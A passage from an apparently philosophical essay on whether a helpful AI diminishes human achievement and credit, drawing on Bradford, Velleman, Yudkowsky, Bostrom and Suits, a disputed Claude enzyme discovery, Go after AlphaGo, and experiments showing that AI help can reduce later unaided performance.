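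The three weeks may still count as an achievement. In *Failure*, Bradford writes that a difficult and competent attempt can be an achievement even if it misses its goal. If the postman tried sensible approaches and understood why each one failed, he deserves credit for that, though he has not found the proof.

Bradford also explains why being told can be worse than remaining stuck. She argues that many of our aims are to do one thing rather than another. A first-time marathon runner might aim to run the whole course rather than stop and walk. If he walks, he has failed, but if a tornado cancels the race, he has neither succeeded nor failed. Similarly, the postman might aim to find the proof himself rather than hear it from someone else. He can still succeed while he is stuck, but once the AI has told him the key step, he has failed, and he can't unlearn it and try again. If the AI told him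 without being asked, it would also have taken away his choice about whether to hear it.

The example also shows why decisive help need not take much credit away from a person. The postman may never have found the proof without the textbook, but he learned only a general method from it and still had to see how it applied. Being told the key step may be no more decisive, but it takes away more of his credit because finding that step was what made the problem hard.

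The hard part differs from one theorem to another. If six months of intricate work remain after the key idea, a person who gets the idea from an AI and does that work has a good claim to much of the result. An AI could also give away the domino proof through a series of hints, each leaving the postman slightly less to notice for himself. No single hint would deprive him of the proof, but ten together might leave him nothing to notice.

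### Gaps, spread and swaps

Daniel Tigard replied to Danaher and Nyholm, also in 2021, that strictly speaking there are no achievement gaps. Danaher and Nyholm had modelled the idea on responsibility gaps. Suppose a self-driving car kills someone, and neither its owner nor its maker could have foreseen or prevented the accident. It may seem right to blame somebody even though nobody deserves it. An achievement gap would likewise require that it is fitting to praise someone even though nobody deserves the praise. Tigard thinks these conditions can't both hold. He imagines receiving a birthday message from a long-lost friend and then learning that her calendar sent it automatically. Once he knows this, he no longer thinks anyone has earned his thanks.

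This is a fair criticism of the name. Tigard accepts that workers may miss opportunities for achievement and supports the kinds of policy Danaher and Nyholm suggest. But he argues that the workers can't be harmed in the way Danaher and Nyholm claim, because once we identify those workers, we see that they deserve no praise for the result. That doesn't follow, because a footballer whose manager leaves him on the bench deserves no praise for the team's goals but has still lost the chance to score one.

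Scripter accepts that automation will open some gaps but questions whether people will have fewer achievements overall. Suppose an AI lets a rural doctor diagnose cancer as accurately as a specialist at a famous hospital. The specialist's skill no longer sets her apart, and both doctors lose the achievement of making a difficult diagnosis. But the rural doctor can now save patients she would have lost. Scripter calls this "achievement spread", which occurs when a machine takes over a subordinate task and so helps less skilled people achieve the larger aim.

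He also describes achievement swaps, in which a machine frees people to achieve something else. An economist told him that statistical work thirty or forty years ago involved many difficult calculations. Software now does most of them, and economists spend the time on the conceptual side of modelling, which is also difficult but which they enjoy more. Scripter gives the humbler example of bank tellers, who had more time to advise customers once cash machines handed out the money.

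Scripter himself raises an objection to achievement spread. He describes a healer who can cure any illness with a touch. Her patients are very lucky, but she has achieved nothing, because curing them takes her no effort. If a company then sold her power to everyone, there would be far more cures but no additional achievements. Scripter replies that AI diagnosis isn't like this, at least in the near and middle term, because treating patients, operating on them and comforting them will still be hard.

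That reply works well for a hospital with one capable diagnostic program. It is less convincing for an AI that can also choose the treatment, operate and comfort the patient, because the AI could do better at any task the doctor swapped to. Scripter doesn't predict how often spread and swaps will outweigh gaps, but a benevolent AI with very broad abilities would bring most doctors closer to the miraculous healer.

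Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their examples. In an Amazon warehouse, a handheld scanner shows workers which items to fetch and where to go. Danaher and Nyholm count this as a loss of achievement. Scripter answers that choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and that moving so many items so fast is still physically hard. But the workers have lost control over their movements, and managers can use the scanner to monitor their pace and dismiss those who fall behind. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap. The distinction affects what an employer should do, because prizes for the fastest worker might restore a sense of achievement without giving workers back control over their movements.

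### Sharing credit

People share work all the time without feeling that they have lost anything. Unlike prize money, credit can be shared without leaving less for each person. Edmund Hillary's achievement was not halved by Tenzing Norgay's presence, since both men climbed Everest and it was very hard for each of them.

Teaching works in much the same way. A pupil who learns a piano sonata over a year can be proud of playing it, and her teacher can be proud of having taught her. Even if she could not have learned it without him, she now has the skill and uses it when she plays. If he played the sonata at the concert while she turned the pages, the performance would be his. Tools can also leave a person's credit intact. An astronomer who discovers a comet through a telescope couldn't have seen it without one, but she had to know where to look and recognize what she saw. If software searches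 the images and marks the comet for her, she deserves much less credit for the discovery.

In these cases, people keep their credit when their own part was difficult and they did it competently. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, the person's part is very easy. Morris arrives at the station in Chicago, stops the first adult he sees and asks the way to the Sears Tower. The stranger gives him excellent directions. Morris now knows where the tower is, but he is right mainly because the stranger knows the city.

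Lackey uses the case of Morris against the view that anyone who knows something deserves credit for getting it right, as a basketball player does for a skillful shot. Defenders of that view reply either that Morris doesn't really know the way and deserves no credit, or that Morris does know it and deserves credit after all. Riggs, one of these defenders, doubts that Morris knows. Lackey argues that neither reply succeeds. Bradford also denies that knowledge is an achievement, but her reason is that competence already involves knowledge, so an account of knowledge as an achievement would be circular.

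Morris may deserve a small share of the credit, since he chose someone sensible to ask and understood the answer. But he only wanted to find the tower, so he has little reason to mind how much credit he gets, whatever the right theory of knowledge is. A person who needs the domino result for some other purpose is in the same position when an AI gives her the proof. The postman would learn just as much from the AI, but he would lose the chance to find it out for himself. He and the AI could share credit for the proof at (d), though his share would only be for subtracting two from 32.

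The stranger in Chicago can take credit for the directions, whereas perhaps no human deserves credit for the AI's key step. That might bother a prize committee, but it doesn't affect the postman's claim to credit, because he would have done just as little if his neighbour had supplied the step.

A person who directs an AI may have a better claim to the achievement. In the preprint *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare using a language model, under certain conditions, to being the senior author of a research paper. They argue that someone who has a model write even a complete draft can meet the accepted criteria for authorship in many fields, and that anyone who rejects this conclusion should revise the criteria. It is less clear whether to accept the conclusion or revise the criteria. A senior author who chose the question, saw which results mattered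 and caught the mistakes has done difficult work, but one who only obtained the grant may already get too much credit.

The person who had the idea may also get too little credit. *Who Gets Credit for the Idea in the Age of Generative AI?* (Centre for AI in Education, 2026) points out that academic records show much more clearly who led a project or wrote a paper than who first framed the question. AI could make this worse, because a senior colleague who hears a student's idea in a meeting can now turn it into a polished proposal much faster. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, describes another source of confusion about credit. Academic publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI help, but disclosure damages their reputations, most of all when the help was substantial. Authors therefore have a reason not to disclose the help that most affects how much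 credit they deserve.

### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times reports the company's account in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA sequence database for 21 hours, and one noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the genes for a known enzyme and a mystery protein. Anthropic said its researchers gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. The DNA arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

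Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared important ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

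*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Scripps News) quotes an email in which Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding." *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* (NDTV) notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work, and that Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims to have found the repeating pattern beside the enzyme.

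The dispute is about who contributed to Anthropic's discovery, and whether Claude drew on Mestre's findings can't be determined from the amount of work either side did. If Claude found the pattern without them, Mestre's four years of work were just as difficult and he was just as competent, so on Bradford's account his achievement stands. He may lose the recognition that comes with being first, and he has learned that others could have reached the finding without him. Anthropic's biologists would deserve credit for the instructions and the experiments, but not much for noticing the pattern. If Claude did draw on his findings, Mestre also contributed to Anthropic's discovery, and the company owes him credit.

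### Whether the loss matters

Suppose an AI drops a hint so subtly that the postman believes he found the key step by himself. He is delighted and never learns the truth. Whether he has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well.

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) explains that it seems strange that something I never experience could affect my well-being. On this view, the secret hint does not make the postman worse off. If three weeks of frustration outweighed his pleasure at the end, the AI should have given him the hint on the first day. A hedonist can still object to help that makes people bored or ashamed, or that takes away the enjoyment of solving things.

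In *Failure*, Bradford doubts that every worthwhile achievement brings more pleasure than pain. She also objects that hedonism can't distinguish achieving something from having the experience of achieving it. Many people say they would refuse to enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give them any experiences they liked, and she thinks one of the main reasons is that they want real achievements.

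On desire-based theories, a person's life goes better when he gets what he wants, whether or not he knows he got it. Even the secret hint frustrates the postman's desire if he wanted to find the proof without help, but it takes nothing from him if he only wanted the answer.

This fits the case of the postman well, but it implies that people lose something only if they still want achievements. Children who grew up with a benevolent AI might never want to prove or write anything themselves, and a desire theorist wouldn't count that as a loss. Bradford is inclined to think that achievements can be valuable even for people who don't want them. She adds that desire theories give no extra value to satisfying a desire that was difficult to satisfy.

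According to objective list theories, several things are good for a person in themselves. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives pleasure, important knowledge, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy as examples. On this view, a person who let an AI do everything difficult would be worse off in at least one respect, even if she were happy and wanted nothing else. She might still be better off overall, since the AI could give her more pleasure and more time with her friends. Because the achievement has to be significant, losing the chance to solve a domino puzzle may be no great loss, whereas losing a life's work would be. Bradford complains that the list doesn't explain why achievement belongs on it, and she wants perfectionism to provide that explanation.

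Achievement might also matter apart from making a person better off. *Achievement, wellbeing, and value* (Bradford, 2016) considers whether it could be good in itself or give a life meaning. If so, even a hedonist about well-being could think the novelist had a reason to write her own ending, though she would have been happier if the AI had written it.

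## Help that is offered and declined

Suppose the novelist decides to write the ending herself. The AI accepts her refusal and doesn't raise the subject again, though she can change her mind at any time. Every word of the book will be hers, so she will deserve as much credit as if the AI had never offered. The offer therefore seems to have done her no harm.

### Why an extra option seems harmless

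*Dworkin on Choice*, a page of Pomona College course notes, gives the usual argument that an extra option leaves people who want it better off and nobody worse off, because nobody has to take it.

The argument compares three situations. In N, nobody makes an offer. In D, someone makes an offer and the person declines it. In A, she accepts it. The argument then assumes two things:

1. D is as good for her as N.
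2. She will choose whichever of D and A is better for her.

She therefore ends up with max(D, A), which cannot be worse than N. The reasoning is valid, so an offer can do harm only if one of the assumptions is false.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin attacked this argument in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), which first appeared in 1982. Most of his examples are counterexamples to the first assumption. The philosopher David Velleman took up Dworkin's examples in *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised).

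A night cashier in a shop is better off if he can't open the safe. If he could, robbers would have a reason to point a gun at him, and he would sensibly open the safe while wishing he had never known how. Velleman also cites the economist Thomas Schelling on bargaining, where a union leader whose members forbid him to accept a pay cut may get a better deal than one who is free to accept, because the employer knows he can't give way. In both cases, other people treat a person differently because he has the option, whether or not he uses it.

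Velleman adds the case of a dinner invitation. Until a colleague invites you, you stay at home by default, but once she does, you have to either go or refuse. Suppose staying at home uninvited is worth 10 to you, going is worth 8, and refusing her is worth 5. Going is then the right choice, but it still leaves you 2 worse off than if she hadn't asked.

A person can also take an offer of help as a judgement on their ability. A pupil who is keeping up in class may lose confidence when his teacher offers him extra lessons, and may soon need them. The novelist could likewise take the AI's offer as a judgement on her draft, and she would have good reason to trust that judgement. An AI could avoid this by making the same offer to every writer, since the offer would then not depend on the quality of her draft.

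But offering help to everyone has a different drawback. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, describes Dworkin's reply to John Rawls. Rawls argued that people choosing the basic rules of their society would want the most extensive liberty possible, because nobody has to use it. Dworkin answered that everyone else gets the liberty too, and a person may object to what others do with it even if she never uses it herself. Similarly, the novelist can be worse off if all her rivals accept the AI's help, even though she never does.

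### Having to explain a refusal

Velleman's main argument concerns euthanasia. He supports it in some cases but opposes giving patients the option as a right. He assumes that patients never choose badly, so that his argument doesn't depend on the worry that they will.

Ordinarily, nobody asks a terminally ill woman to justify being alive. Once her doctor can offer to end her life, other people will see her as choosing to live, and may expect her to justify that choice. Her family bear much of the cost of her care, and she may suspect that they will find her reasons weak, even if they say nothing. If she refuses the offer, she risks losing their respect for her as a reasonable person, and their company may be most of what makes her life worth living. She could then be better off accepting the offer, although she would have been best off never receiving it.

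Dworkin had made a similar point about pregnancy. According to the Pomona College notes on his essay, prenatal testing and legal abortion together made having a child with a condition such as Down's syndrome more a matter of choice. Parents who decline the test have still made a choice.

A benevolent AI's offer of help could burden someone even if he declines it. Suppose a man bathes and feeds his elderly mother, and an AI offers a robotic carer that would do it more gently and never drop her. He says no. Before the offer he was simply looking after his mother, but now his sister can ask why he insists on doing it himself. If their mother slips in the bath, he will be to blame for refusing the carer as well as for the slip. This happens even though the AI hasn't penalised him for refusing and may not think he made a mistake.

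How much this matters depends on whether other people will accept his reasons. *'Alive by default'* (2019), a critical discussion of Velleman's argument, describes the burden as having to justify oneself to one's peers in order to seem reasonable. The novelist can meet that burden easily, because nearly everyone will accept "I want to write it myself" and nobody gets hurt if her ending is worse than the AI's. Nobody will accept, or should accept, a parent's reasons for turning down a reliable diagnosis for a feverish child. The son is in a harder position than either, because his reason is good but his refusal also leaves someone else worse off.

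The AI might try to spare him by first asking whether he would like to hear about the carer. Velleman points out that this usually fails, because asking someone whether she wants an invitation is about as awkward as inviting her. The AI might instead say nothing until he asks. That works only while his sister doesn't know what the AI can do. Once everybody knows that it would help anyone who asked, he has to explain why he hasn't.

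### Temptation

The second assumption was that people choose what is best for them. Yudkowsky agrees that a perfectly rational agent would lose nothing by having an inferior option, but argues that real minds are different, since even considering an option takes effort. He remarks that you could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the winning move were the only legal one.

Yudkowsky's better example is a computer game in which the player fights through a long, difficult level. A corridor beside the level, always visible to her, leads past all the enemies to the goal, where she would get everything she could have won by fighting. She bought the game for the fighting and never enters the corridor, but Yudkowsky thinks its presence would still make the game less fun. One of his readers recognised the feeling from Skyrim, a role-playing game that lets players change the difficulty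 at any time. He preferred the harder settings but felt tempted to turn them down after every difficult battle.

The novelist's chance of giving in also grows over time, and she can't unread the AI's ending once she has asked for it. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that she asks on any given day, and the book takes her two years. If the days are independent, the chance that she holds out for all 730 of them is 0.999⁷³⁰, or about 48 per cent, so she is slightly more likely than not to ask at some point.

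In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky considers more damaging temptations. MinibearRex (2013), who reposted the post for discussion, dates it to 25 December 2008 and summarises its warning that it is dangerous to live where one failure of resolve in a lifetime can lead to permanent addiction or a botched change to your own brain. Yudkowsky took the idea from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which helpful machines called Sophotechs will give adults almost anything. When a young man named Phaethon comes of age, his father warns him that one rash moment can destroy his memory or judgement, and that the law forbids anyone to force a cure on him. Yudkowsky objects that even people strong enough to choose correctly every time may not want to have to be that strong.

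He suggests that the more dangerous an act is, the less help people should get with it. Someone who wanted to alter her own brain would have to learn the neuroscience first, and what she learned might convince her not to do it. This wouldn't forbid her anything she could do by herself, but the AI would sometimes withhold help for her own good, which raises the question of paternalism.

The evidence that having many options is harmful in itself is weak. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argued in *The Paradox of Choice* that having more options often makes people less satisfied, partly because they regret the ones they gave up. But when Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 studies of the effect in 2010, the average effect was virtually zero, with more choice helping in some experiments and hurting in others. Most of those studies were about shopping. The corridor is a different problem, because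 it is a single option that makes everything else the player does unnecessary.

People can protect themselves to some extent. Yudkowsky orders dessert quickly and puts the menu away so he won't look at the other items. The novelist could tell the AI to refuse any request about her ending until she has finished a draft. That instruction hardly helps if she can cancel it in a second, but making cancellation take a week would let her change her mind without letting her give in after one bad afternoon.

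### Shallow and deep redundancy

Even if she isn't tempted, the novelist now knows that the AI could finish the book without her, which makes her effort redundant. This differs from the million-dollar top-up, where her work made no difference to how much money she ended up with. If the AI respects her refusal, the book's ending does depend on her work, but only because she chose to decline the help.

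Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly every paid job, and people have to find something else to do with their days. He regards this as a fairly superficial problem, which a society could solve by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature, food and conversation. In deep redundancy, which he calls the post-instrumental condition, the effort people put into their leisure is unnecessary too. They don't have to exercise, because tiny robots condition their muscles while they sleep, or study, because an AI can edit new knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

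A retired man who takes up swimming shows the difference between shallow and deep redundancy. He swims partly because he likes the water and partly because it is good for his heart. Shallow redundancy gives him more time to swim. Deep redundancy removes the health reason, and he may find that he liked the water less than he thought. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's book as finding that many activities people think they value for their own sake, including shopping, exercise and learning, lose much of their appeal when they no longer serve a purpose.

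Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about the Culture, whose humans need to be needed by Minds that can do without them. *Amputation of Destiny* compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children are supposed to defeat the White Witch, although the lion Aslan could do it without them and in the end mostly does. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within itself was the urge not to feel useless, and that its people justify their comfortable lives by the good works it does for less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do those works better and faster, and that helping victims can't give life a lasting meaning because one day there may be no more victims.

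A commenter thought humans might still be useful because of comparative advantage. Even if one country is better than another at making everything, both gain from trade when each concentrates on what it gives up least to make. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, but the human gives up only one, so the human should make widgets. Another commenter answered that this assumes supporting the human takes no resources. If the same resources could support a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, whereas one Mind and one human could make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Even if the society keeps the human for other reasons, he contributes only one of the 501 widgets, which is unlikely to make him feel needed.

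The wish to be needed is also awkward to satisfy, because it requires someone else to be in need. A doctor who loves her work shouldn't hope that people stay ill so she can keep curing them. She can reasonably be glad to be useful while people are sick, and sad for herself when no one is. She loses something when an AI cures her patients, but that loss wouldn't justify asking it to stop.

Yudkowsky would therefore keep superintelligences off the humans' "playing field", or else give human-level minds different emotions. He rejects a third solution, in which the Minds give humans small roles that the Minds could fill better. He also imagines people slowly growing into Minds, which would end the problem for anyone who chose to. None of this helps the novelist very much. She could live with a superintelligence that stayed away from novels, but the doctor's patients would suffer if it didn't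 practice medicine.

### The climber and the helicopter

A climber sets out for the summit of Everest on foot. A helicopter hovers nearby, and the pilot offers to take her to the top for free whenever she likes, but she declines.

The climb is still difficult for a climber who declines the helicopter. Difficulty depends on the method, as Bradford argued, and the slope is as steep and the air as thin as they would be without the helicopter. In one respect the climb is harder, because at every bad moment she has to decide again not to get in. If she reaches the summit, she has achieved what she would have achieved without the offer.

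Whether it is still worth doing depends on why she wants to be up there.

| Her reason for going to the summit | What the free helicopter does to it |
|---|---|
| To bring oxygen to a stranded party | She should take the helicopter, and walking would be wrong |
| To see the view | She has little reason left to walk |
| To get there by her own strength | Her reason is as good as before |
| To face real danger | Her reason survives only if the pilot will not rescue her |
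| To keep a promise to her late brother that she would climb it | Only climbing will do |

Someone with several of these reasons may find that the helicopter has removed some of them. A mountaineer who carried supplies to stranded parties used to climb and save lives at the same time. Now that the helicopter delivers the supplies, she has to choose between the two, and if she climbs, she does it only as a hobby.

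Her relations with other people have also changed. If she dies on the mountain, her children will know that she could have reached the top in an hour. She may also get less admiration, though this is far from certain. The Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* of Bostrom's book points out that people can already hire a helicopter to the summit, and everyone agrees that it doesn't count. An easy way up doesn't spoil the climb as long as climbers and their friends still care how a person got there.

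The difficult case is someone who declines help because she wants to face real danger. Bostrom mentions in passing that a perfect society might set aside zones without its usual protections, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. The reviewer likes this idea best of anything in the book, but asks what should happen if the dying climber shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. She might agree on a safe word before she set out, but that would remove most of the danger, and without one she would be asking a benevolent AI to let her die.

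### Games and what they lack

The climber's refusal has turned her ascent into something like a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. He breaks this down into four parts:

- A goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball's being in a hole.
- Means that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
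- Rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand.
- An attitude: the player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

The climber fits all four. Her goal is to be at the summit, her permitted means are her own hands and feet, and she rules out the helicopter because she wants to climb. An explorer with no other way up would make the same movements without playing a game, since the obstacles are necessary for him. A very capable helper could turn much of ordinary life into games by making its obstacles unnecessary.

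Suits thought this wouldn't be bad. He imagines a utopia where people can immediately have whatever they want, and argues that they would be left with playing games. Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) explains why playing them might be worthwhile. A good game is difficult, and succeeding at something difficult is valuable even if the goal is trivial. The player also accepts the rules partly because they make the game difficult. If difficulty is good, she is pursuing a good thing for the reason that makes it good, and Hurka thinks this attitude has its own value.

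The usual objection, that games lack stakes, is too strong as it stands. Yudkowsky makes it about the Culture, whose people, he says, play incredibly complicated games that have no lasting consequences and are not part of the story of their lives. But a footballer's career can decide where he lives, who his friends are and whom he marries. His stakes are partly money and partly what other people think of him, however, and a benevolent AI would make the money irrelevant.

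Some activities also lose something by becoming games. The novelist started writing because she had something to say and wanted to find out how to say it. If she now refuses the AI's help only to keep the work hard, she is playing a game of writing by an inefficient method, and may feel that she is doing something less worthwhile than before. But she may refuse because she wants the book to express what she thinks. The AI's ending, though better, wouldn't do that, so her own effort is necessary however good the AI is at writing.

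Sport might not survive in its present form either. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer imagines that scientists understand genes and training well enough for a computer to predict exactly how much any weightlifter will lift in two years. A few people with the right genes would compete to follow the programme most exactly, and one would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Football would be harder to predict, but if players could buy robot bodies, the richest would win. Somebody would have to decide which advantages were unfair, and the reviewer suspects that sporting talent would then mostly mean skill at arguing about the rules.

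### Purposes that come from other people

Bostrom is more hopeful. He argues that lives in a deep utopia could hold enough pleasure and beauty to make up for any shortage of meaning. People could also have what he calls artificial purpose, from tasks and challenges that an AI designs to make full use of their abilities.

A purpose can also come from another person. In an example from the *Book Review*, one person pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest. Taking a helicopter to the top wouldn't satisfy the pledge, so the second person has a reason to climb. The first person benefits too, because she has helped give someone a purpose. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and it is close to the made-up roles that Yudkowsky rejected. Anyone who wanted the climber to be happy could just not make the pledge.

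Other commitments are less contrived. Bostrom suggests that people could honour their ancestors or take part in religious rituals, which a robot can't do for them. If your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do so. According to The Independent, he calls purposes like these "sociocultural entanglement", a term that also covers caring for someone and making a present by hand. A daughter who knits her father a scarf knows that a machine would knit a better one, but the machine can't supply what he wants, which is a scarf from her.

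This seems to be the best answer to redundancy, because the person's own effort is part of the result and nobody invented the need for her sake. It also applies to the son who looks after his mother, if she prefers him to a gentler carer. But it works only if people continue to want things from particular people. If the mother came to prefer the robot, her son would have nothing left to do for her, and even a well-meaning AI could not change her preference back.

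Bostrom also considers whether life could have meaning if no one were useful. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, and people whose effort is redundant would not meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which utopia would give us more opportunity to do. His own theory of meaning allows for this.

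Matthew Hammerton, who reviewed Bostrom's book, accepts that this is one plausible theory but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, which anyone would need to know before concluding that they make up for a lack of it. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains more bluntly that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers and then runs out of time.

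Another reviewer thinks the worry may be parochial. He notes that Bostrom only briefly mentions Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose, though they seem to offer a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. The reviewer also expects that his feelings about needing a purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years. He may be right, but that is little comfort to a fifty-year-old doctor who has just lost her patients to a machine.

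### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

Other professionals kept playing, and they improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Players made significantly better moves after programs had overtaken them. They also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

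The program sets the standard in this comparison, so players could raise their scores partly by memorising its moves. The increase in new moves suggests they were doing more than repeating old human patterns, though some of those moves may have come from the program. The study measured how well people played, but did not measure how much they enjoyed it or whether it still seemed worthwhile.

Any Go professional could now get a better move than his own from a computer, but the rules forbid it during a match. A player therefore doesn't have to resist the computer's help or explain why he hasn't used it, and he can still learn from it at home. Velleman makes a similar point about duelling. Where duels are legal, a man who refuses a challenge loses his honour, but if nobody can fight one, he has no challenge to refuse. The rule in Go protects the contest between human players, but it couldn't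 help Lee if he wanted to be better at Go than anyone or anything else.

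## What reliable help does to effort and skill

The ban on computers in Go matches also means professionals must still be able to find good moves themselves. Most work has no such rule. If the novelist gets stuck on a scene, she can ask the AI to fix it, and do the same with the next one. As Yudkowsky remarks, help that people trust removes the pressure to use their own strength.

The worry is that someone who expects dependable help will stop trying sooner when the work gets hard, so she will practise less and her skill will stop growing or decline. Working alone would then feel harder, which would give her another reason to ask for help. But any of these steps might not happen. She might spend the time she saves on a harder scene, or learn more from the AI's version than from another evening of being stuck.

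Persistence, skill and enjoyment don't always change together. Persistence is how long a person keeps trying without help, and skill is how well she does without it. A pianist can dislike practicing scales and still improve, and a writer can enjoy working with an AI while getting worse at writing alone.

To measure skill, researchers have to test people without the AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with an AI from how well they perform unaided after using one. A calculator improves almost anyone's score on a page of sums, but that score doesn't show whether they can add on their own. Most of the experiments below therefore give some people an AI while they work and then test everyone without it.

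Researchers often report the gap between two groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If d is 0.4, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 66 per cent of the other group, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip problems and weren't penalised for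 wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table gives the results after participants lost access to the AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved (AI group / control) | Problems skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
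| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% / 11% (d = 0.27) |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% / 1% (d = 0.42) |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers, so more of the weaker people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping problems was too small to distinguish from chance. For fractions, the evidence that people did worse is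 stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner. In the reading experiment, the researchers found both effects.

Results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and those people later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People who used the AI for answers also skipped more problems (13 per cent) than those who used it for hints (5 per cent).

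People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The remaining 12 per cent said they had not used it at all, and they solved 89 per cent of the test problems. They had worked without AI, much like the control group, which solved 77 per cent, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the short pretest showed no significant difference. Differences in ability or determination may also partly explain why those who asked for answers did poorly. They can't explain the overall gap between the AI group and the control group, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

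Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Someone who has just received ten answers, each within seconds, may come to feel that a problem shouldn't take five minutes. She has also missed the chance to find out that she could have solved those problems herself. Both reasons are plausible, but people may also have been annoyed at losing the AI halfway through. The control group lost its sidebar too, but that sidebar only held examples they had already seen, so losing it was probably less annoying.

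The test also came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so the effect may fade within an hour. Participants received the same small fee however well they did, and someone who gives up on fraction problems in a study may still persist for years with her own novel. The experiments do show that 10 to 15 minutes of help can change how well people perform immediately afterwards, so it is worth finding out what several years of help would do.

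### Learning less

The best-known school experiment is by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version set up to give hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI. Students with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably different from the control group's.

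The hint-giving version therefore seems to have prevented most or all of the harm, but it produced no detectable gain. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice as those who practised alone, but learned about as much. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated what both AI groups had learned.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 working programmers to complete two tasks in at most 35 minutes using Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74). Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a slightly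 larger gap.

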